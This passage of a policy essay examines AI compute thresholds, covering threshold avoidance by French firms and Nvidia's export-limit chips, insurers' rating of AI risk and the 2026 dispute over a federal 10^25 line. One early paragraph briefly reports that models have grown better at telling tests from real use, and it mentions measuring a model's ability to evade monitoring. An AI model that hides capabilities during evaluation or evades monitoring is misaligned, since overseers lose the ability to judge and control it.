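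This reply answers much of Hooker's argument. A filter only has to find most of the strongest models, because new dangers are likely to appear in those first. If these models turn out to be harmless, regulators have some reason to think weaker ones are too.

But the reply holds only if the strongest models are above the line. Transformer could reasonably write in 2024 that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 and the Claude models have since made that less true, though outsiders cannot tell how much less because companies keep their compute totals secret. If Nesov is right that Mythos and Fable are above 10^26, California's line still covers Anthropic's strongest models, although it misses most of what the company released in 2026. If either family is below it, the filter has failed at its main task. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to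 disclose which is the case.

Finding that a model is dangerous is also less informative about other models than finding that it is harmless. If the strongest model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, regulators need to know how many weaker models can do the same, and they can't learn that from a fixed compute line. Inferring from strong models to weak ones also works only within a single kind of model, since a harmless result for a chatbot is little evidence about a model trained on viral genomes. Even among general-purpose models, Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems failing at some tasks that look easy.

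These problems are stronger reasons to lower the compute threshold and supplement it than to abandon it, because capability evaluation, the main alternative, also has faults. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so an evaluation may miss dangerous abilities. Kaplan would track several measures, including a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also warns that developers could adjust training to make loss look worse without weakening the model, which would make loss easier to game than compute.

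Transformer suggests that a law could also cover any model about as capable as those above the line. It calls this "a bit of a fudge", but the rule would be close to the EU's power to designate smaller models, and it would have let regulators include DeepSeek-V3. Applying the rule requires testing models below the line. This is easier for language models, because researchers and competitors compare them on public benchmarks within days of release. Biological models have far fewer users and no comparable routine of outside testing, so a regulator would probably have to pay for the tests.

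## French firms with 49 employees and chips built for export limits

Some models fall below a compute threshold because their developers have found ways to train them with less compute. A developer might also keep a model below the threshold on purpose, to avoid the duties that apply above it. Economists have ways to detect this behavior, and French companies with 49 employees are one of the best-known cases. In AI, the clearest examples are chips that Nvidia designed to stay under American export limits.

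A compute threshold is a notch, a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in costs or legal duties. Anyone who would land slightly above a notch has a reason to stay slightly below it. Economists call the resulting excess of cases just below the notch "bunching".

### Counting the missing firms

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council to represent the staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee, set up a profit-sharing plan, and send the government monthly reports on its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

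To find out whether companies avoid these duties, an economist needs an estimate of how many firms of each size would exist without them. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to

n^(−β)

On logarithmic scales, this is a downward-sloping straight line. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) estimated that β was about 1.8 for French manufacturers in 2000. At that slope, there should be only about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

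Suppose 500 firms have 40 employees. The power law then predicts about 347 firms with 49 employees and 335 with 50. If tax records show 450 and 150, there are 103 more firms than predicted just below the line and 185 fewer just above it. Repeating this for every size near the line gives the total excess below it and the total shortfall above it.

The French tax data show a spike at 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. The excess of firms begins at about 46 employees, and the gap above the threshold ends at about 59. Some firms remain in the gap, which Garicano and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in measuring size. Firms also tend to stay at 49 employees; 12% of firms had exactly 49 two years running, compared with 4% at 47.

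Above the gap, the number of firms falls along a line with the same slope as before, but lower. Garicano and colleagues used this drop to estimate what the duties cost. If the duties cost every firm the same fixed sum, a firm with 500 employees would hardly notice, and the line would return to its old height. If the cost rises with each worker, all the larger firms hire fewer people and the line stays lower. In their model, the new height as a fraction of the old one is

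T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

Here τ is the factor by which the duties raise the cost of labor, and θ measures how quickly output grows as a firm adds workers. Earlier research put θ at 0.8, which means that 10% more workers produce about 8% more output. With that value, the drop in the French data implies that the duties raise labor costs by 2.3%. With β at 1.8, an increase of that size lowers the line by about 9%. The estimated increase in labor costs is sensitive to θ, falling from 5.9% when θ is 0.5 to 0.7% when θ is 0.9.

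The jump in cost at 50 employees is fairly small. Garicano and colleagues estimate it at about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, and each worker beyond that adds a cost of 2.3% of a wage.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly, and 1.3% if they adjust fully. Workers and large firms lose, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and have none of the duties. When wages adjust fully, nearly all of the 1.3% is the cost of complying, and the output lost because people work in the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP. Garicano and colleagues count compliance as waste because workers don't appear to accept lower pay in return for the protections, but they concede that this could miss wider benefits, such as lower health care spending if there are fewer accidents.

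### Firms that only report 49 employees

Companies report their own headcounts in the tax data. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated the headcounts from payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, the spike at 49 disappeared. Payroll records are harder to falsify because each entry is a person for whom the company pays social security contributions.

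Many firms of all sizes report too few employees, often through carelessness or a different way of counting. But the share that do so jumps from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tend to leave out one person, firms with 51 tend to leave out two, and so on, so they report 49 more often than honest mistakes would explain.

Companies risked little by under-reporting, because the headcount on a tax return does not affect their tax and labor inspectors use other definitions of size. But that headcount is often the only public measure of a company's size, so unions have to rely on it to find companies that ought to have a works council. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% once reported size passed 49, but hardly changed when the size calculated from payroll passed 50.

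Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much. They pointed to heavy penalties and to 2,190 state inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also found that investment and hours per worker rise just below 50, as they would if firms were making do with fewer people. But underreporting headcount also raises these ratios. A firm with 53 employees that reports 49 appears to invest 8% more per worker than it does.

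Their better reply is that payroll data give a similar cost estimate, because the estimate depends mostly on the lower line above the gap. That may be right, since a firm with 200 employees can't pass for one with 49, so it has to bear the duties. But without a real spike at 49, it is harder to be sure that the 50-employee rules caused the drop. The spike in the tax returns shows that many managers wanted to avoid the duties, but it is poor evidence that they kept their companies small. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast as similar firms that did not.

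### Chips built for the 2022 limits

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing performance of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Processing performance is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

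Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia had announced the A800, a version for China. It later made the H800, a version of its newer H100, and then the H20. Nvidia's published specifications for the models used in large servers show what changed:

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | What it gave up |
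|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | – |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | A third of the A100's link speed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 3,350 | – |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 3,350 | More than half of the H100's link speed |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | about 4,000 | 85% of the H100's processing performance |

The A800 and H800 kept all of the A100's and H100's performance on AI work. The H800 was more than three times over the performance limit, but the rule didn't cover it because its links to other chips were slower. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Gupta and Reddie name DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as leading models that Chinese firms trained on chips that complied with the export rules. The limits may still have slowed these companies, since nobody knows what they would have built with H100s.

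A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. It dropped link speed as a criterion and covered every data-center chip with a performance of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to catch small but efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. Controls now applied to chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

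The H20 has a performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of both conditions. It is much worse than the H100 for training, but it has the same link speed and higher memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read stored data, and it often determines how fast a model can write its answers. The H20 was therefore good for running models, at a time when developers were starting to use much more computation on each answer. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20 as well, then allowed sales again that summer.

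French employers could report 49 employees by leaving people off a form, but Nvidia actually slowed the links between its A800 chips. As with Bond and Crocker's chosen traits, whether this reduced the danger depends on how much link speed contributes to it. Slower links made the A800 somewhat less useful for large training runs and hardly affected work that fits on a few chips.

### The export rules in late 2026

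The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, has since replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, although its performance is nearly seven times the H20's.

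AMD's MI325X has a performance of about 20,900, less than 1% below the new limit. The Bureau apparently set the limit just above an existing product, since AMD launched the chip in 2024 and the rule names it as an example of a covered chip. Products bunched just below a limit are therefore evidence of avoidance only if they came after the limit.

The January rule makes it hard to design a chip to fit the export limit. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments to American customers. The volume limit alone would exclude a chip made only for China, such as the H20. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

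These conditions depend on officials who are willing to enforce them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the Bureau had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Other rules depend on who uses a chip. A company based in China, or with a parent company there, needs a license even for chips it installs in another country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centers over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this by requiring a license for chips sent to overseas data centers that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies from China and other countries under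 a US arms embargo. It also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

That interim rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau is accepting comments for 60 days, so the details may change.

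### Whether AI developers bunch below compute thresholds

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training a weaker model, relying on computation that the law does not count, or reporting a lower total. No one seems to have published a test of whether developers do this at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and the public data are probably too poor to support one.

Bunching below a compute threshold would be hard to detect because there are so few models. Garicano and colleagues had data on about 41,000 manufacturers, while Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Suppose that 8 models would normally fall in a band just below a threshold, and that developers move 5 more into it to avoid the duties that apply above it. Chance alone would put 13 or more models in that band about one time in sixteen, so the count would be suggestive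 evidence of avoidance at best.

Errors in the estimates are a worse problem. When Garicano and colleagues simulated firm sizes with a typical error of about 15%, the bunching was still visible, but with errors of about 65% it was almost impossible to see. Outside estimates of training compute can be off by much more than 65%, as Nesov's figure for the Opus 4 models seems to have been.

Developers' own totals would be more precise, but the French tax returns show that self-reported numbers can produce a spike without any change in behavior. The European Commission's 30% tolerance could cause a similar spike.

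Public data do show that some developers openly crossed a compute threshold. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds the EU's threshold, in July 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, which exceeds the US threshold for biological models, while President Biden's executive order was in force. Both cases are weak evidence of how developers respond to heavy duties, because the order's duties were light and the EU's did not begin until August 2025.

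Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations is also hard to interpret without the total for each model. Several totals at 9.5 × 10^25 would be grounds to suspect that Anthropic was keeping models just under the threshold, but totals of 3 × 10^25 would not. Anthropic's support for a lower threshold is evidence against deliberate avoidance.

Better training methods should lower training compute in general, but they give developers no particular reason to stop just short of 10^26. Avoidance should instead produce a cluster of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it, and the cluster should move if the threshold does. If California lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25 and new models then clustered just below that level, efficiency would be an unlikely explanation. The repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 removed a 10^26 threshold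 and could have provided such a test, but too few models were close to it.

A regulator with access to developers' records could better detect avoidance of a compute threshold by comparing the planned size of each training run with its final size. A company that repeatedly cut its runs from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.8 × 10^25 operations would need a reason other than avoiding the threshold, such as a shortage of chips.

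A developer's motive for staying below a compute threshold does not change how dangerous its model is, but it does affect the remedy. If developers are trying to avoid regulation, regulators have reason to change the incentives around the threshold. If developers are using compute more efficiently, there is reason to move the threshold or add another way of finding dangerous models.

### Remedies for bunching and what they cost

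Using several traits helps only if the rule combines them in the right way. The 2022 chip rule covered chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing only one trait. The January 2026 rule reserves its easier review for chips below both its limits, so a manufacturer would have to reduce every trait that was too high.

A rule that covers anything above either limit also catches more harmless products. In the invented example of 100 models, the compute threshold caught 7 of the 10 hazardous models and 13 of the 90 harmless ones. Suppose a regulator adds a second trait that works equally well and is independent of the first. Covering models that exceed either limit would catch about 9 hazardous models and 24 harmless ones. Covering only those that exceed both would catch about 5 hazardous models and 2 harmless ones. The regulator would also have to measure the second trait,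 which could mean testing many models that now need no tests.

Duties that increase gradually with compute give developers less reason to stay just below a threshold. If crossing 10^25 operations added $10 million in costs all at once, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 could save the full amount by cutting the run by 9%. If the costs instead rose steadily from zero at 10^25 to $10 million at 10^26 on a logarithmic scale, the same cut would save only about $400,000.

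Duties that rose gradually with compute would remove most of the reason to stay just below a threshold, but they would still burden developers. In the French estimates, most of the cost came from the part that rises with each worker, which affects firms far above 50 employees. Many AI duties are also hard to increase gradually. For example, a developer either tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon or does not. A legislature would probably introduce duties in steps, such as notification at one compute level and testing at a higher one. The burden would still jump at each step, but by less, and the lowest step might cover developers who now have no duties.

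Since a 2019 law, some duties in France, including profit-sharing, apply only after a company has exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. A manager no longer has to hide a temporary rise in staff, but employees of a growing company wait much longer for their rights. A five-year delay would make little sense for AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites growth of four to five times a year in the compute of notable models, which is at least a thousandfold over five years.

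Anti-avoidance clauses extend a duty to arrangements that achieve the same result in a different way. Examples include licensing based on a parent company's location, the EU's one-third rule for modified models, and the fine-tuning clause in California's vetoed SB 1047.

Such clauses burden many people who are not trying to avoid the rules. Under the November chip rule, data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters have to investigate who owns their customers. A Brazilian company with no connection to China now needs a license for advanced chips. The clauses also create new boundaries to argue about. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers or social media users, so companies will have a reason to describe their systems as recommenders.

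Independent measurement is an easier remedy where a third party already holds the data. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the French government use payroll records to check which companies have passed 50 employees, which would require no new reporting. Cloud companies know how much computing they have rented to AI developers, but no third party has a similar record for developers that own their chips. A regulator would have to inspect those developers' systems or rely on what they report.

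Regular revision is the only one of these remedies that also deals with efficiency gains, and it has the longest record in chip exports. It tends to be slow. Nvidia took about a month to offer a chip that complied with the 2022 limits, and the government took a year to respond. Revision is also expensive for companies that followed the old rule. When the government began to require licenses for the H20, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

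Officials who can move a threshold may do so for reasons unrelated to risk. Gupta and Reddie argue that the US never defined precisely what harm its chip limits were meant to prevent, so arguments about security turned into bargaining over industrial advantage. The US restricted the H20 in April 2025 but allowed H200 sales that December, which fits this account. A legislature could limit this problem for compute thresholds by requiring the regulator to publish its evidence on risk with each change, though this would slow revision further.

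## How insurers rate AI risk

Unlike the officials who set compute thresholds, insurers lose money when they misjudge AI risk, so the traits they choose to assess are useful evidence about what predicts losses. In their public documents, insurers ask what an AI system is for, how it performs in tests, and sometimes what it can do without human approval or whose model it runs on. None of these documents lists training compute as a factor in the price.

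### Exclusions for generative AI

Many business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, call the result "silent-AI exposure". For example, if a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, the lawyer's negligence policy may cover the client's claim, even though the insurer didn't consider chatbots when setting the price.

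In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, the basic cover businesses buy against claims for injury and property damage. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The definition applies regardless of size, so a small program that drafts replies to restaurant reviews is in the same class as the most capable model in the world.

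The exclusions are optional, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes, and some insurers have sought their own. A specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but said the extent of adoption might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to set up a federal-state working group before the current templates develop into a second generation of exclusions.

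A smaller group of insurers sells cover for AI failures. Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's of London, is probably the quickest to price it. Its chief executive told Ross (2026), a reporter for S&P Global, that it can quote within an hour from "high-level factors": who supplies the customer's base model, what the customer uses it for, and what kind of business the customer runs. Pricing from these factors is class rating, while Munich Re and Armilla examine the particular system, which is closer to individual rating.

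### Munich Re's performance cover

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018. A typical customer is a software company that promises its clients a model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the model catches fewer, Munich Re pays for the resulting losses, and the clients don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

According to *Insuring AI*, a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter (Prosiegel, 2023), the insurer first looks at how a company built its model, including the business problem, the data, the training, and the plans for monitoring and updates. It then reviews performance data, including stress tests and how results vary over time and between subsets of the data. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the cover as "model-agnostic", with a premium that depends on the model's quality and the stability of its performance.

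A model's stability can matter more to an insurer than its average quality. Suppose two hypothetical models each screen $100 million of attempted fraud a month, and both come with the 99% guarantee. Model A catches 99.4% on average, with a monthly standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Model B catches 99.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the monthly results follow a bell curve, A falls below 99% in about 9% of months and B in about 2%. A's shortfalls are also larger on average. The insurer should expect to pay about $12,700 a month for A and $850 for B, so A costs about 15 times as much to insure despite its higher average.

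Generative models are harder to test because many questions have no single right answer. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* therefore limits the evaluation to one task. The developer must define which inputs the system accepts, and the test should cover a representative sample of them. If the application runs on another company's foundation model and that model gets worse, Munich Re can pause the cover, change the guaranteed threshold or charge more. Coverage limits vary by policy, and Souter (2026), in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, reports that AI vendors can buy up to $15 million of cover through one partner insurer.

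These documents mention model size, but not as a rating factor. The white paper discusses the number of parameters and the burden of repeated training when it covers energy and water use, which Munich Re does not insure. The FAQ says that a model with billions of parameters may memorize and reproduce training images, which could lead to a copyright claim.

### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla designs and sells AI liability policies for underwriters at Lloyd's, who bear the losses. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives the example of a retailer whose chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer does not offer. If customers sue for the refunds, the policy pays the settlement and agreed legal costs, above a deductible. It also covers mistakes by AI agents, leaks of confidential data and some regulatory fines. The most a policyholder can claim is $25 million in total and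 $5 million for any one model.

The underwriters set the price from a technical review of each system and from Armilla's own data on AI risk. They don't have years of claims data, but Armilla's Karthik Ramakrishnan told Reuters (2025) that the company had tested many AI products and could estimate the chance of failure by domain, use case and application. The policy can also specify a measure the system must meet. In another of Armilla's examples, the policy covers clients' claims after an AI purchasing agent falls below its agreed order accuracy and sends their orders to the wrong suppliers.

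Under an earlier product, described in Armilla's *AI Warranty Term Sheet v3* (2024), a customer could recover up to the annual cost of a model that missed the performance and fairness targets in Armilla's assessment. The warranty did not cover use with data that was incomplete, inaccurate or misleading compared with the data Armilla had evaluated. The customer had to give the vendor a chance to fix the problem first.

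Both insurers therefore treat a test result as valid only for the use they tested. A model's training compute stays the same whether a company uses the model to answer billing questions or to approve loans. This makes compute simpler to administer, but it does not reflect a change in use that an insurer would want to know about.

### Certificates for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that raised $15 million at launch (Fortune, 2025), combines insurance with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Outside auditors check an agent's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests. The voice AI company ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before insurers would cover them.

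In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It suggests that banks could measure their exposure to an AI agent using factors such as how many kinds of financial action the agent can start, the largest transaction it can make, how sensitive the records it can read are, and how long staff would need to detect and reverse an error. AIUC argues that assessing the foundation model alone cannot show whether a company has set up its agent safely. It recommends repeating the relevant tests after a material change, such as a new model version, a new tool or a higher spending limit. These recommendations are for banks and may differ from the factors AIUC uses to set its own prices. AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside assessments.

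In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser sees a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor also chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings.

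AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by a security vendor, says that a licensed partner insurer pays them and AIUC earns a commission. If so, AIUC could lose its partner after a run of bad results, but it would not bear most of the loss. Armilla is in a similar position, so the views of Lloyd's underwriters are better evidence than Armilla's own.

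### Why insurers might ignore compute

Insurers may leave out training compute because it adds little once they know how often a system makes mistakes at its actual task. Applicants often could not supply the figure anyway, because they rent models from developers that do not disclose it. Compute could still be useful to a regulator who wants a warning before a model exists and can be tested.

The policies also cover different harms from those that compute thresholds target. Munich Re describes its *aiSure* cover as suited to frequent, low-severity events, in contrast to traditional insurance against catastrophic loss. California's SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, 40 times Armilla's highest limit of $25 million. An insurer with that limit pays the same whether an AI system causes $30 million of damage or $30 billion, so it has no financial reason to find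 out which models could cause the larger loss. The missing compute figure is therefore fairly good evidence that compute adds little to predicting a business's everyday AI losses, but it is almost no evidence about catastrophes.

### One fault and many claims

Even small losses can ruin an insurer if many happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that pay $1 million each, and each policy has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years.

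Now suppose that 500 of the customers use the same foundation model, and half of each one's risk comes from a fault in the model that would affect them all. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but there is a 0.5% chance each year that all 500 claim at once and the insurer owes at least $500 million. If it collects $12 million a year in premiums, that is more than 40 years' income, so the insurer fails even though it estimated every customer's risk correctly.

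Leung and colleagues consider correlated losses the clearest new problem in AI insurance, because pooling risks depends on losses being largely independent. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not easily price an AI provider's mistake that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Hurricanes also cause correlated losses, but only within one region. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarizes the reinsurance broker's warning that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries.

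Armilla's limit of $5 million per model appears to apply to each customer separately. If so, 200 customers whose products used the same foundation model could claim up to $1 billion in total. An insurer can limit this exposure by capping the number of customers it accepts who rely on the same provider. Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* reports that the company is developing "accumulation controls" for AI. AIUC suggests counting how many institutions share a model.

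Training compute is a poor indicator of the risk of correlated losses. A small model built into thousands of products could cause more of these losses than a much larger model with few users. In the laws discussed so far, the closest thing to a measure of this risk is the EU's designation test of whether at least 10,000 registered businesses have access to a model.

### Insurance for catastrophes

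Some researchers think insurers could learn to rate catastrophic AI risk if the law made developers buy cover for it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) bases this proposal on nuclear power, where insurers model how accidents could happen and regularly send specialized engineers to inspect plants.

Trout accepts that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and one that gives safety advice may annoy customers or be sued if the advice is bad. But no insurer could cover an AI catastrophe alone, so Trout expects insurers to form a pool, as nuclear insurers did. Because members of a pool don't compete, they could share the cost of research and inspections. On this view, insurers might regulate catastrophic AI risk better than public institutions currently can.

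Trout later consulted for AIUC and wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with two of its founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist. The article compares AI insurance with the fire insurance Benjamin Franklin organized in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can measure or reduce catastrophic AI risks well enough to regulate AI safety. A comparison with nuclear power partly supports their doubts. Engineers can break a reactor accident into steps, such as a failed pump followed by a failed backup, and collect data on each. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system would come to cause mass deaths. The insurers now selling AI cover make up for their lack of claims data by testing a narrow task many times, but that method doesn't work for an event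 that has never happened.

A policy limit would also weaken the insurers' incentive. Suppose a pool covers losses up to $10 billion. One model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and another has the same chance of causing $1 trillion. The pool would expect to pay $10 million a year for either, so it would charge the same premium for both. It would still have good reason to make a catastrophe less likely, which is most of what Trout wants from it, but no reason to care how far the harm could exceed $10 billion.

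The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, proposes a way to deal with harm too large for any policy to cover. A company that is already bankrupt loses nothing more if the damage doubles, so he wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct risked a catastrophe. Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion, including its insurance, and its model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company's expected bill is only $100,000. If the same kind of failure has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident instead, punitive damages of $990 million for that accident would make up the $9.9 million difference.

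That calculation depends on knowing that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. If it is 1 in a million, the court has overcharged the company tenfold. Weil's proposal moves the estimation of risk from insurers to courts. Courts are unlikely to be better at it, although they would at least have an accident to study.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance probably won't make developers bear the costs of their risks unless they would otherwise be liable for the harm. In a separate post for the institute, a strong supporter of liability concedes that liability does not solve the shortage of safety research, since much of the benefit of that research goes to other companies. Trout's pool might pay for some of it.

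The pool produces a single price, and with no losses to compare it with, a regulator couldn't tell whether the insurers had measured a model's risk or guessed. If ten competing insurers quoted similar premiums for the same model, that would be some evidence that they could measure its risk, while a fiftyfold difference would show that they couldn't. The exercise in which 32 banks assessed the same loans exposed their disagreement in this way. The regulator could ask the pool's members to submit separate estimates before they agreed on a premium.

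If lawmakers required AI developers to buy insurance, they would have to decide which developers the requirement covers. They could use a compute threshold for that and let insurers set each premium based on inspections and tests.

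## The 2026 dispute over a federal line and who should carry the burden

The United States has had no federal compute threshold since President Trump revoked President Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed one. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations that would apply only to large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that leading models use about a hundred times as much compute and that such a low threshold would hurt start-ups.

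### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic had supported transparency laws such as SB 53. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the risks now called for binding rules, and that frontier models should have to go through technical testing as airplanes do. The company's *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, would cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

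- They develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to publish a safety framework and certify each year that they follow it. They would also have to report on their risks every six months, let an independent evaluator examine their most capable models, and guard those models against theft. An agency would review the two conditions at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

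In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarizes it. Under the bill, independent evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report any catastrophic risk they found to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge before it could block the model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the June framework.

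In this scheme, compute and company size determine only who is examined. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to pay for evaluations and reports but could keep selling the model. A threshold set somewhat too low would therefore do much less harm than it would if crossing it barred release.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks had questioned Anthropic's motives well before there was a bill. In October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to their own advantage.

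In a post on X quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP and argued that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

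A figure of 10^27 operations is plausible for the largest training runs, which would have reached roughly that size by late 2026 at the growth rates that Kumar and Manning report. But four days after Sacks spoke, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sacks's figure therefore seems to fit the largest models better than the most capable ones. He used it to criticize Anthropic's line rather than to propose his own, but a legislator who took it as a guide would probably miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

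The size condition determines whether the bill would cover start-ups. If the October text keeps the June condition, a start-up with $100 million in AI revenue and $400 million in research spending would have no duties, however much compute it used.

The word "eventually" strengthens the objection. The compute condition already excludes few well-funded companies, since a run of 10^25 operations costs only millions of dollars, and it will exclude fewer as computing gets cheaper. The revenue condition rises with inflation, but revenue from AI will very likely rise much faster. The rule would cover a software company that trains its own model and gets a tenth of its $6 billion in sales from AI features. Over several years, the rule could therefore reach many established technology companies, though still few start-ups, unless the agency raised the figures in its yearly review.

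Which companies a threshold covers also depends on whose compute counts. A company might fine-tune an open model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Anthropic's framework does not specify whether the original training counts toward that company's total. SB 53 counts only compute that the developer has used or intends to use itself. If a federal law counted the original training, many companies could cross 10^25 without running a large training job, and only the size condition would exclude them from the law. For most of Silicon Valley, whether the original training counts probably matters more than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

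### The FRONTIER Act

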